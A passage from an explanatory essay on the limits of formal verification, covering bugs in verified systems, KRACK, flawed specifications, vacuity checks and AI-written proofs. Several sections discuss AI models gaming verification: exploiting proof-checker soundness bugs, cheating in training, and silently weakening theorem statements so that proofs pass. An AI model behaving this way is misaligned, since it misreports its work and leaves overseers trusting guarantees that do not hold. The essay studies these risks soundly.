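So far this is a precaution. Breitner wrote in December that, to Breitner's knowledge, no AI agent had tried to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions. The cases that seemed to show this were publicity stunts. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* has two writers, one of whom says the Collatz disproof was part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses Candle. Breitner is well placed to notice such behaviour in public projects, but cannot see what happens when AI companies train their models. The co-writer who described the Collatz launch finds it unclear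 whether OpenAI discovered all of its Lean bugs on purpose or found some because a model was cheating in training.

The two writers, Max and Thomas, have bet $256 on whether a flawed proof could go undetected for long. Max will win if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes the recommended checks, and at least two experienced Lean programmers who examine and discuss it need 48 hours or more to discover that it is flawed. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs, and expects some AI models to exploit them, but thinks that Lean's users have many ways to inspect a proof and that at least one of them will show something odd if the proof relies on a bug.

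The bet concerns proofs of famous results, which experts read within hours. A proof that some company's software meets its specification may have no human readers, in which case only the checkers can catch a mistake.

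## What still goes wrong in verified systems?

A system can crash, lose data or expose secrets even when its proof is valid and every checker works. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for such failures in three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017).

A *distributed system* runs on several computers connected by a network. The three systems in the study keep copies of the same data on several servers, so the service can continue if one crashes. Such systems are hard to build correctly because a server may fail at any moment, and messages may arrive late, twice or not at all. The servers handle these problems by following a *protocol*, a set of rules about which messages to send and how to respond to them.

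IronFleet and Verdi implement protocols that make a group of servers behave like one reliable server. Chapar offers a weaker guarantee called *causal consistency*, under which anyone who can see a reply can also see the message it answers. All three were research prototypes. Verdi and Chapar have proofs in Rocq, and IronFleet's are in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier.

Fonseca and colleagues read the code and the specifications. They also ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted writes to disk and produced spurious errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they tried bugs already known from unverified systems as well. The 16 bugs were distributed as follows:

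| Place | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Layer joining verified code to the outside | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Proved protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Bugs at the edge of the proof

Most of the bugs were in the *shim layer*, the unproved code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk and its users. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its shim layer sent messages by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate them. In one test, a client stored the value "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". A second client read "Request" and stored "Reply" elsewhere. The network then delivered the first client's original message again, and the server overwrote "Request" with "NA". A third client could now see the reply but not the request, which causal consistency forbids.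 Chapar's developers correctly answered that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes, but UDP does not meet that assumption.

Other shim-layer bugs were more ordinary. Verdi, for example, saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events but erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment destroyed both. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make servers crash or hang.

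The worst bug in the tools made IronFleet's verifier accept every program, even one that asserted something false. A script read the verifier's output but stopped at a line that reported no errors. The next line reported that the prover, the program that does the logical work, had crashed. It crashed every time because IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the proofs went unchecked even though the logic was sound.

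IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. If a client sends a request to add one to a counter, gets no reply and sends it again, the counter should go up by only one. IronFleet's code handled repeated requests correctly, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled that handling by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug.

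One of Verdi's bugs is hard to classify. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server tried to list everything the first had missed, ran out of stack memory, and crashed. Rocq had generated the crashing function from verified code. Fonseca and colleagues count the bug as part of the shim layer because the proof did not cover memory use. That is reasonable, but it means that "no bugs in the proved protocols" does not rule out crashes in verified code.

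### The comparison with unverified systems

Fonseca and colleagues also examined 555 bugs reported over one year in four widely used unverified systems. Twelve were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They declined to compare total bug counts between the verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones do far more, have far more users and had their bug reports collected differently.

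The 12 protocol bugs are about 2% of the sample. About 70% of the bugs were in data storage on individual machines and in management tools, so proving only the protocol correct would have prevented few of the reported problems.

The lack of protocol bugs in the verified systems could also be partly luck. In the unverified systems, 12 bugs were in the protocol and 46 were in the parts that most resemble a shim layer (communication, recovery and saving data to disk). If proof made no difference, and each of the 11 shim-layer bugs in the verified systems had the same 12-in-58 chance of being in the protocol instead, the chance that none would be in the protocol is (46/58)¹¹, or about 8%. This rough calculation suggests that the study needs support from other evidence.

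### A Wi-Fi proof that left out a step

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi traffic. Researchers had already proved that an attacker cannot learn the encryption key and that the method of encryption is secure (Vanhoef, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, 2017). These were not machine-checked proofs of software. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) describes the 2005 work on how devices agree on a key as consisting of proof sketches.

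When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the router to work out a fresh key. After the third message, the laptop *installs* the key, meaning it starts encrypting with it. It also sets a counter to zero and increases it with every packet it sends. The key and the counter together determine a stream of bits that the laptop uses to scramble the packet. The same counter value must never occur twice with the same key, because an attacker who knows what one of the two packets contained could then work out the stream and read the other.

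Messages sometimes get lost, so the router sends the third message again if it receives no confirmation. In a *key reinstallation attack*, or KRACK, an attacker blocks the confirmation. The router then repeats the third message, the laptop installs the same key again, and the counter goes back to zero.

The attacker never learns the key, so the theorem that the key stays secret is still true. But the proof did not model key installation, so it could not rule out a key being installed twice. The encryption is secure only if counter values do not repeat, and nobody had proved that the message exchange ensured this. As Vanhoef pointed out, the parts had been proved separately but not in combination. A proof assistant would not have caught the problem by checking the steps, because the steps were correct.

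In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens got around the first repairs, including their own proposed countermeasures and a slightly different one in the official standard. Cremers and colleagues then built the first formal model of WPA2 detailed enough to reproduce the attacks. The model included repeated messages and a power-saving mode that might have seemed irrelevant to security. They proved that some of the later countermeasures work in this model.

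### A memory error underneath a verified program

lean-zip is a verified program for compressing files. According to Lean (2026), the proof assistant's website, an AI produced it by translating zlib, a compression library written in C, and then proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing data and then decompressing it always returns the original:

decompress(compress(d)) = d.

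In April 2026 the theorem covered all data smaller than one gigabyte. By June it had an adjustable limit instead.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes asked an AI agent to break lean-zip, a verified program, after removing its theorems and documentation so that the agent would not know it was verified. The agent ran the program about 105 million times on altered files and found two bugs, both in code that the proofs did not cover.

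One bug was in lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives, which had no theorems proved about it. Each archive records how much data it contains, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without checking whether the file was that large. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in how Lean's runtime manages memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because it needs 24 for its own records. But it does the addition with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program write far more. The error affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

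kirancodes found it remarkable that the agent had discovered no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. The proofs may deserve little of the credit, because Lean normally prevents programs from writing outside an array even if nobody has proved anything about them. The unproved archive code had no memory errors of its own either. The theorem mainly rules out wrong output, whereas the agent's tools were designed to detect crashes and memory errors.

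### Can a proof ever apply to a machine?

These failures are consistent with the philosopher James Fetzer's argument in *Program verification* (1988) that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing how programs perform "is not even a theoretical possibility". In his view, an algorithm is an abstract object, like a triangle in geometry, so people can prove things about it with certainty. But a running program is part of a chain of physical causes, and we can learn what physical things will do only from experience, which never gives certainty.

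Computer scientists reacted angrily to Fetzer's article. In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published it, researchers objected that verification had never aimed to provide an absolute guarantee. But Fetzer had some reason to think it had. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes Hoare's statement that all the consequences of executing a program can, in principle, be found from its text by pure deduction.

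Barwise thought both sides were partly right. People who verify programs often confuse a mathematical model with the thing it describes, and Fetzer was right to separate the two. But all applied mathematics has this gap, and applied mathematics is still useful when the model is accurate enough. Computers may be easier to model than most physical things, because people designed them and know how they work. Fetzer later wrote in an online discussion that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so the disagreement was smaller than it had seemed.

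The cases above support Fetzer's premise, because in each one the theorem was true but the real system failed. Chapar's theorem was about a network that delivers messages reliably, the Wi-Fi proof was about devices that never install a key, and lean-zip's theorem assumes a runtime that adds correctly.

But none of these failures was due to physics. UDP's behaviour is well documented, the Wi-Fi standard allowed the third message to be repeated, and Lean's runtime contained a programming error that a proof about the runtime could have exposed. Somebody could have included each of these facts in the model, as Cremers and colleagues did for Wi-Fi.

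*BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), an essay on what security proofs deliver, mentions a problem closer to the one Fetzer had in mind. In a *rowhammer* attack, a program changes bits in a computer's memory without writing to them, by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. In formal models, a memory cell normally changes only when something writes to it. Researchers can add this effect to their models now that they know about it, but they could not have discovered it through a proof.

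Fetzer was right that no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do, but this does not make verification pointless. Paulson (2025) argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that engineers have to deal with every assumption, though not necessarily with a proof. Many of the assumptions that failed were easy to test. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed only at the boundaries of the verified code, and these tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

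The word "proof" may itself mislead people. Murray and van Oorschot observe that civil engineers also rely on mathematics but do not call a bridge "formally verified". In February 2018 they found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although seL4's own website explained that the proofs do not guarantee this.

### Does proof deserve the credit?

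Verified programs may have few bugs for reasons other than the proofs. They are usually small, experts write them, and their designers keep them simple to make a proof possible. They also get far more attention per line than ordinary software. In a discussion of the distributed systems study on a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, argued that instead of comparing verified systems with ordinary ones, we should ask which method produces the most reliable software for a given amount of money, or reaches a given reliability most cheaply.

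Nobody has fairly compared seL4's proof with testing and review. That would require a similar kernel on which equally skilled people had spent as much time on testing and review as the proof took, and no such kernel exists.

It is also unclear which part of the work makes verified software better. Murray and van Oorschot quote Jonathan Shapiro, another developer of secure systems, who thinks the benefit comes mostly from having to understand the problem rigorously, and much less from completing the proof. If so, an unfinished proof might provide much of the benefit with less effort.

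Murray and van Oorschot describe a case where careful work on a proof helped even though the theorem missed a flaw. When researchers finished seL4's confidentiality proof in 2012, they warned that the theorem might not cover processor state that the kernel never reads. Within a month, a colleague found an example on the processor they had used for the proof. The kernel did not clear some hidden state when it switched between programs, so one program could use it to signal to another. The researchers then used a detailed model of the processor to look for other cases.

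To make a proof easier, people may also change a program or restrict how others can use it. The seL4 confidentiality theorem, for example, required users to turn off interrupts from devices, so programs had to keep checking each device for events. In 2018 two cryptographers added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, and proved the modified version secure. The proof did not apply to the version people were using, and adopting the change would have made connections slower to set up.

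Murray and van Oorschot ask how many of the changes people make for the sake of a proof also stop real attacks. Some might stop none, and a few might create new weaknesses. Nobody has measured this, and they think that without such measurements it is impossible to show convincingly whether proofs are worth the effort.

As with CompCert and seL4, the best evidence that proof itself reduces bugs comes from comparing proved and unproved code within the same project. Verdi's team wrote both the proved protocol code and the unproved shim layer, yet eight bugs were in or around the shim layer and none were in the protocol.

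This comparison is imperfect because developers of a research prototype probably spend much more time on the protocol than on the code for saving files. As in CompCert, the unproved code may also be harder to get right.

IronFleet helps with the second of these doubts. A server that has fallen behind may need a lot of data at once, and UDP limits message size. The unproved code in Verdi and Chapar ignored this limit. Oversized messages could crash Verdi's servers or stop them from answering clients, and could corrupt Chapar's stored data. IronFleet's developers had proved that their messages always fit, and Fonseca and colleagues found neither this bug nor any other in its shim layer. So proof can also work at the edge of a system, where Verdi and Chapar had most of their bugs.

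Proving that every message fits within the size limit had a drawback in IronFleet, because its developers had to restrict the replicated data to what fits in a single message. A programmer could have imposed the same restriction without proving anything, but Verdi's programmers did not notice that they needed to deal with the size limit. Developers who attempt the proof have to deal with it, because the proof cannot succeed otherwise.

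## How can a specification be wrong, and how would anyone find out?

Some mistakes in a specification make the proof impossible. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) gives the example of a sorting function whose specification requires the output to equal the input. No working sorting function can satisfy that, so the proof fails, but the engineers may spend a long time searching the program for a bug before they suspect the specification.

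The more dangerous mistakes make the proof easier. The specification may demand too little, such as requiring only that a sorting program's output be in order, or it may assume too much about the inputs, so that the theorem covers fewer cases.

### Four kinds of mistake

*Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) looked for such mistakes in aws-c-common, a C library of basic data structures that much of Amazon's security software relies on. Amazon's engineers had written 169 small proofs about it, covering more than 20,000 lines. They used *bounded model checking*, in which a tool turns a program and its specification into a logical formula and searches for any input, up to a fixed size, that violates the specification. Each specification is also written in C, and it states some assumptions, calls a function, and then asserts what should be true.

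Priya and colleagues spent a year moving all 169 proofs to a second tool, SeaHorn, and 153 of them to a third. They reported no new bugs in the library but several in the specifications, including some that had been there for at least two years.

One specification was too weak. The library keeps text in buffers, each with a capacity (how much it can hold) and a length (how much it holds now). The definition of a valid buffer should have required enough memory for the full capacity, but it required only enough for the length. A buffer with a capacity of 100, a length of zero and no memory therefore counted as valid. Every correct buffer also meets the weaker definition, so the library's ordinary tests did not expose the mistake.

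Another was partly *vacuous*, meaning that it placed no real demand on the program. In a proof about swapping two items in a priority queue, somebody had written "and" instead of "or", creating a condition that could never be true, so the tool never evaluated the assertions that depended on it. Contradictory assumptions can make a whole theorem vacuous in the same way, because no input satisfies them all. Goldweber and colleagues mention a verified smart contract, a program that handles money on a blockchain, whose specification was partly vacuous. The people who inspected the specification had not noticed this, and in January 2022 the company Notional Finance found a flaw in the contract that allowed double spending.

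A third specification tested for the wrong error. The function multiplies two numbers and reports an error if the product is too large to store, but the specification tested whether their *sum* was too large. To save time, the proof considered only zero and the largest possible number as the first factor. With those two values, the sum is too large whenever the product is, so the proof succeeded. Priya and colleagues think Amazon's correction arguably introduced a different mistake. Verification replaces the library's multiplication function with the tool's own overflow test, so the corrected proof compares that test with itself and checks none of the library's code.

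A specification can also omit something that matters, as IronFleet's omitted the requirement to carry out each request exactly once. In Amazon's library, a proof about looping over a hash table replaced the function that deletes an entry with a *stub*, a short stand-in. The stub didn't lower the table's count of entries, as a real deletion does. When Priya and colleagues put the real functions back, the count could fall below zero, because the assumptions about the table wrongly allowed it to hold more entries than its count recorded. The stub had hidden this second mistake because it never changed the count.

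### Vacuity detection

*LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying chip designs, gives a standard example of a vacuous result. The property "every request is eventually followed by a grant" is true of any system that never receives a request. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer and colleagues with identifying this problem in 2001 and finding an efficient way to detect it.

The test is to replace part of the property with something impossible and try the proof again. For example, if the property is "every request is eventually followed by a grant", replacing "a grant" with "false" turns it into "every request is eventually followed by something that never happens". A system can satisfy this only if it never receives a request. So if the proof still succeeds, the system satisfied the original property without having to grant anything.

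Priya and colleagues used a version that checks whether the program can reach every assertion, and it found the mistake in the priority queue. Amazon's coverage report, which lists the lines that the verification exercises, had already shown that the assertions involved never ran, but nobody seems to have noticed. Coverage reports are hard to interpret because some lines go unused for good reasons, so there is no obvious threshold for passing, and an unreachable assertion is a much clearer warning.

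Vacuity detection also helped reveal the mistake about buffers, though less directly. SeaHorn's model at first assumed that every memory request succeeds, which made some assertions unreachable. When Priya and colleagues dropped that assumption, one proof failed, and its counterexample pointed to the weak definition. Their report led Amazon to review all its proofs of this type and fix many other problems.

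One practical difficulty is that compilers sometimes delete an unreachable assertion before the detector can examine it. The detector also finds only assertions that are never tested. It would have missed the specification that confused sums with products, because the program did reach that assertion.

### Reading the statement of a theorem

Mathematicians who use proof assistants have the same problem. On the blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This mistake is fairly harmless, because anyone who tries to prove the statement will fail. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would not be exposed this way, because the proof could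 still succeed.

Sometimes the Lean code states a different theorem from the paper's main one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Buzzard reports that around 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this, but readers who see Lean code next to a paper can easily assume that it proves the paper's main theorem.

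Experts can usually judge a short statement quickly, but some statements are very long once we include the definitions they use. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom Math's computer-checked proof states the theorem in a file that imports over 250,000 lines of Lean, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. If we assume, for illustration, one error per 1,000 lines, the chance that 5,600 lines contain no errors is below 1%.

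Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But if a definition were too broad, the list would cover too much, and the theorem would be easier to prove.

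### Verified programs with no postconditions

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, ask three separate questions about a program that an AI model has written and verified:

- Does the verifier accept it?
- Does the proof refer to the specification?
- Does the specification say what the user wanted?

They answered the second with a simple automatic test for programs in Dafny. A Dafny function can have *postconditions*, which state what must be true when it finishes. The test checks whether at least one postcondition mentions something defined in a separate specification file.

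They then rebuilt an existing system that uses Dafny as an intermediate step in writing Python, and ran it with the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems, ten times per problem. The last two columns of the table give shares of the accepted programs:

| Problems | Accepted by the verifier | Has any postcondition | Has one that refers to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
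| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the "verified" programs had no postcondition. The verifier had proved something about them, for example that they finish, but not that their answers are right.

The model was not necessarily cheating, since the example in its instructions, copied from the original system, had no postcondition either. The example had a list of test cases, which Dafny assumes will pass during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of reporting a single verification rate, not the system or the model.

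The 1.9% figure also needs care, because a proof can be meaningful without a reference to a separate specification, as when the postcondition is "the result is twice the input". A postcondition can also refer to a definition that is always true, and so pass the test without constraining the program. The share of programs with no postcondition is therefore more informative.

Vempaty and colleagues studied the third question using their own system, which rejects any component that fails the reference test. A specification can pass this test and still be too weak. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result not be negative. The function can then return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still meet its specification.

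Their system produced 1,080 fully verified Rust solutions to one set of problems, and 124 of them (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On a second set, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests. Of the 1,316 verified solutions in the second set that passed the tests, only 41% also passed a stricter evaluation, which included running each postcondition on right and wrong answers. All these results come from one AI model.

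### Does a Lean proof confirm the written proof?

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" in finite time. The proof came in two versions, a paper in ordinary mathematical prose and a formal proof in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) accepts that the theorem is correct because Lean has checked it, but questions whether the Lean proof shows that the written argument is correct too.

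In one test, a deliberately wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1 factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When ChatGPT was asked to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the written proof was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches between OpenAI's paper and its Lean proof. One step of the paper limits how large the derivatives of one function can be, using the derivatives of another function up to four orders higher. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to five orders higher, so it proves slightly less. An estimate involving the fluid's pressure also has a different form and proof in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong at either point.

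People who only want to know whether the final theorem is true can ignore these differences, but the differences matter to mathematicians who want to understand the argument or reuse one of its steps, because Lean may have checked a weaker or different version of that step. Similarly, a theorem about a whole verified program does not prove that an engineer's written explanation of how the program works is correct.

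Bastounis and colleagues also prove that a perfect translator is impossible. They imagine a textbook that picks a polynomial p and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. The book then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, there is no such number, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage.

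For k ≥ 9, they prove that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial whether N exists, even with a device that solves the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever stops. No ordinary algorithm can answer that question for every program. More complicated definitions of the same kind make the task harder without limit.

The result is about a translator that must always answer correctly, either with a faithful translation or by declaring that none is possible. It does not rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know", and it has little bearing on ordinary texts, which seldom depend on whether such a number exists. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, but Klein and colleagues proved that every call to the seL4 kernel stops. Faithful translation is possible in at least some areas. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026)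 presents a system that turns written proofs in Euclidean geometry into Lean proofs that follow the same argument.

The textbook example is more useful as a warning about default values. Suppose the equation is x₁ + x₂ − n = 0. Setting x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solves it for every n, so N does not exist. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets N to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the theorem about a number that the text failed to define.

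Translators also make many simpler mistakes. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Other AI models had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who objected. One of them, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book for which Meta reported success with 56% of the statements, and could not find one statement without a fatal error.

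### Ways to check a specification

Engineers can *prove expected consequences* of a specification, as seL4's developers did when they proved that theirs enforces integrity. Goldweber and colleagues suggest doing this for small, concrete cases too. For a sorting function, an engineer might try to prove that 1, 42, 100 is not an acceptable output for the input 1, 6, 7, 2. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, the attempt fails, because 1, 42, 100 is in order. An attempt can also fail just because the verifier needs more help. The bigger limit is that people can test only the consequences they think of.

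They can also *run the specification on examples*, if a computer can evaluate it. This can reveal specifications that are too strict as well as too weak. In *BesFS*, Shinde, Hobor and colleagues (2018) specified a file system that protects programs from a hostile operating system. They proved that the specification rules out a list of known attacks, then ran 31 programs to confirm that it still allows normal use. Like any testing, though, this cannot show that no mistakes remain.

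A third method is to *break the program on purpose* and see whether the proof fails. *MutDafny* (2025) describes a tool that makes small changes to Dafny programs, similar to mistakes a programmer might make. If a changed program still verifies, the specification may be too weak. Fonseca and colleagues did this by hand when they disabled IronFleet's handling of repeated requests. Ji (2024), in *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, combined such changes with the programs' existing tests and confirmed 13 blind spots in the specification of one verified project and 21 in another.

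Goldweber and colleagues change the specification instead of the program. If the program also satisfies a stricter version, the original permits some behaviour that the program never shows. That freedom is often deliberate, as in seL4's top-level description of its scheduler, so people have to judge each case. With this and other methods, they found ten specification bugs across six real verified systems. Comparing a program with its specification may still miss a mistake that both contain.

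*A second, independent specification* might expose such a shared mistake. Maji (2026) tested this idea in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, using the rules for who may join a clinical trial, such as limits on age or blood pressure. One AI model turned the text into a specification, another turned the same text into a program, and Dafny checked whether the two agreed. When the same model did both jobs, the specification and program agreed in only 54 of the 91 documents that allowed a comparison, and contradicted each other in about a quarter of the 91.

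That rate may understate the model's consistency, because Maji had it read the text literally for the specification but infer the doctors' intention for the program. Still, each disagreement gives people a specific passage to examine. Agreement is weaker evidence. In an earlier design, the specification and the program agreed in 50 of 52 documents, but both started from the same list of extracted facts, which left them little room to disagree. In another case, the program passed by calling the specification directly instead of implementing the rules itself. Even versions written separately can share a misunderstanding, as those by Knight and Leveson's students did.

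The last method is for *people to read the specification*, which works best if it is short and easy to find. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) described a proposal to keep each open problem's statement in its own file, so that anyone could quickly see whether a supposed solution had changed it. Reviewers also save time if a statement uses definitions that experts have already checked, like those in Mathlib. But a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. Errors can also persist in short specifications, as the wrong "and" in Amazon's proof did for at least two years.

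### Why no proof can settle the question

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, points out that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches what the user wants, because the specification is formal and the user's intent is not. A proof connects formal statements to each other. To prove that a specification S matches their intention, engineers would first have to express the intention as a formal statement W, and then prove that S and W are equivalent. That proof would not show whether W matches their intention, and checking W against a third statement would raise the same question about that one.

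The extra work can still be worthwhile. People are more likely to notice a mistake if W, like seL4's definition of integrity, is much shorter than S or describes the task differently.

Sometimes people have not decided what they want, or do not agree. IronFleet's specification did not cover repeated requests, and there was a dispute over whether this was a bug. A proof could show what the specification allowed, but could not settle that dispute. Both sides could at least have written the missing requirement down precisely, which is much harder for requirements such as "recognise every pedestrian" or "do no harm".

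## Do the guarantees survive when AI writes the code and the proofs?

AI models make mistakes, and a model rewarded for finished proofs may learn to cheat. Neither problem weakens the guarantee if someone other than the model has fixed the statement to be proved and the checker accepts only valid proofs. In autumn 2026, two large projects applied AI-written proofs to widely used software. Most doubts about these projects concern the statements and the formal models of the machine, not the proofs.

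### Why the prover can be unreliable or dishonest

A proof that a sound kernel accepts is valid whoever wrote it, so an AI model's skill and motives matter no more than a human engineer's, as long as somebody else has already fixed the program and the specification. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

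A dishonest model can waste time by not finding a proof. It can also look for a soundness bug in the proof checker. AI-assisted searches found several such bugs in Rocq and Lean in 2026, so Kleppmann was too optimistic when he thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker. But if the checker is sound, the model can't get an invalid proof accepted.

The model can even write the many lemmas that a long proof needs. A false lemma has no valid proof, and a useless one doesn't help to prove the final theorem. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents write the lemmas and loop invariants, and people review the Lean version of the official standard that the code has to meet. The agents add nothing to the trusted computing base, because Lean checks all their proofs.

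If the model also writes the program, a loose specification becomes more dangerous. A program that provably never crashes could still send its users' passwords to a stranger. Few programmers would write that by accident, but a dishonest one can look for harmful behaviour that the specification doesn't exclude.

### When the same model writes the statement

The protection disappears if the prover can choose what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. One argument contains a deliberate error, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. An AI model translating this step into Lean declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the resulting theorem covers no cases and has a valid proof, even though the original claim is false. Every specially trained translator tested on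 the benchmark silently changed statements in this way, and the translators that handled correct statements best did it most often.

None of this requires an intention to deceive. If training rewards finished proofs and the model controls the statement to be proved, weakening the statement is often easier than fixing the program.

The model may also misdescribe the program. If it reads ordinary source code and writes its own Lean version, any theorem is about that version, not the original code. Tolmach and Klaus mention a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database etcd keeps its servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of a well-known paper about the protocol etcd uses. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In that benchmark, descriptions by leading models scored almost 100% for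 syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real program.

Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress how much expertise verification takes. But their examples come from other people's research, and they accept that letting an AI write everything is an excellent way to find bugs. The head of Claude Code had just reported 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Programmers can confirm each of those bugs, but the claim that no bugs remain depends on a formal model and a specification that perhaps nobody has read.

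One way to avoid a misleading description of the source code is to prove theorems directly about the compiled program, as both of the large projects did.

### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by *fuzzing*, which means running them on enormous numbers of random inputs. Each library has at least one *fuzz harness*, a short program that passes a string of bytes to the library and crashes if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a verification company. The two companies set out to prove that no string makes the harness crash, rather than testing many strings.

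Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, a critical paper from the National University of Singapore, describe the procedure:

1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V processors. For C and C++ code, it adds checks that make the program crash on an invalid memory access or undefined behaviour, which might otherwise go unnoticed.
2. Software combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes. Nobody writes the theorem by hand.
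3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it changes the library. The software then generates a new theorem about the changed program, and Claude proves that one instead.

The theorem requires the program to end normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, with no memory errors or failed assertions, however the modelled operating system responds and wherever it places the program's data. Some harnesses test for more than crashes. If a harness compresses data, decompresses it and compares the result with the original, the theorem implies that the two always match.

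Claude proved such theorems for 239 harnesses in 123 libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

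The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random tests are unlikely to include.

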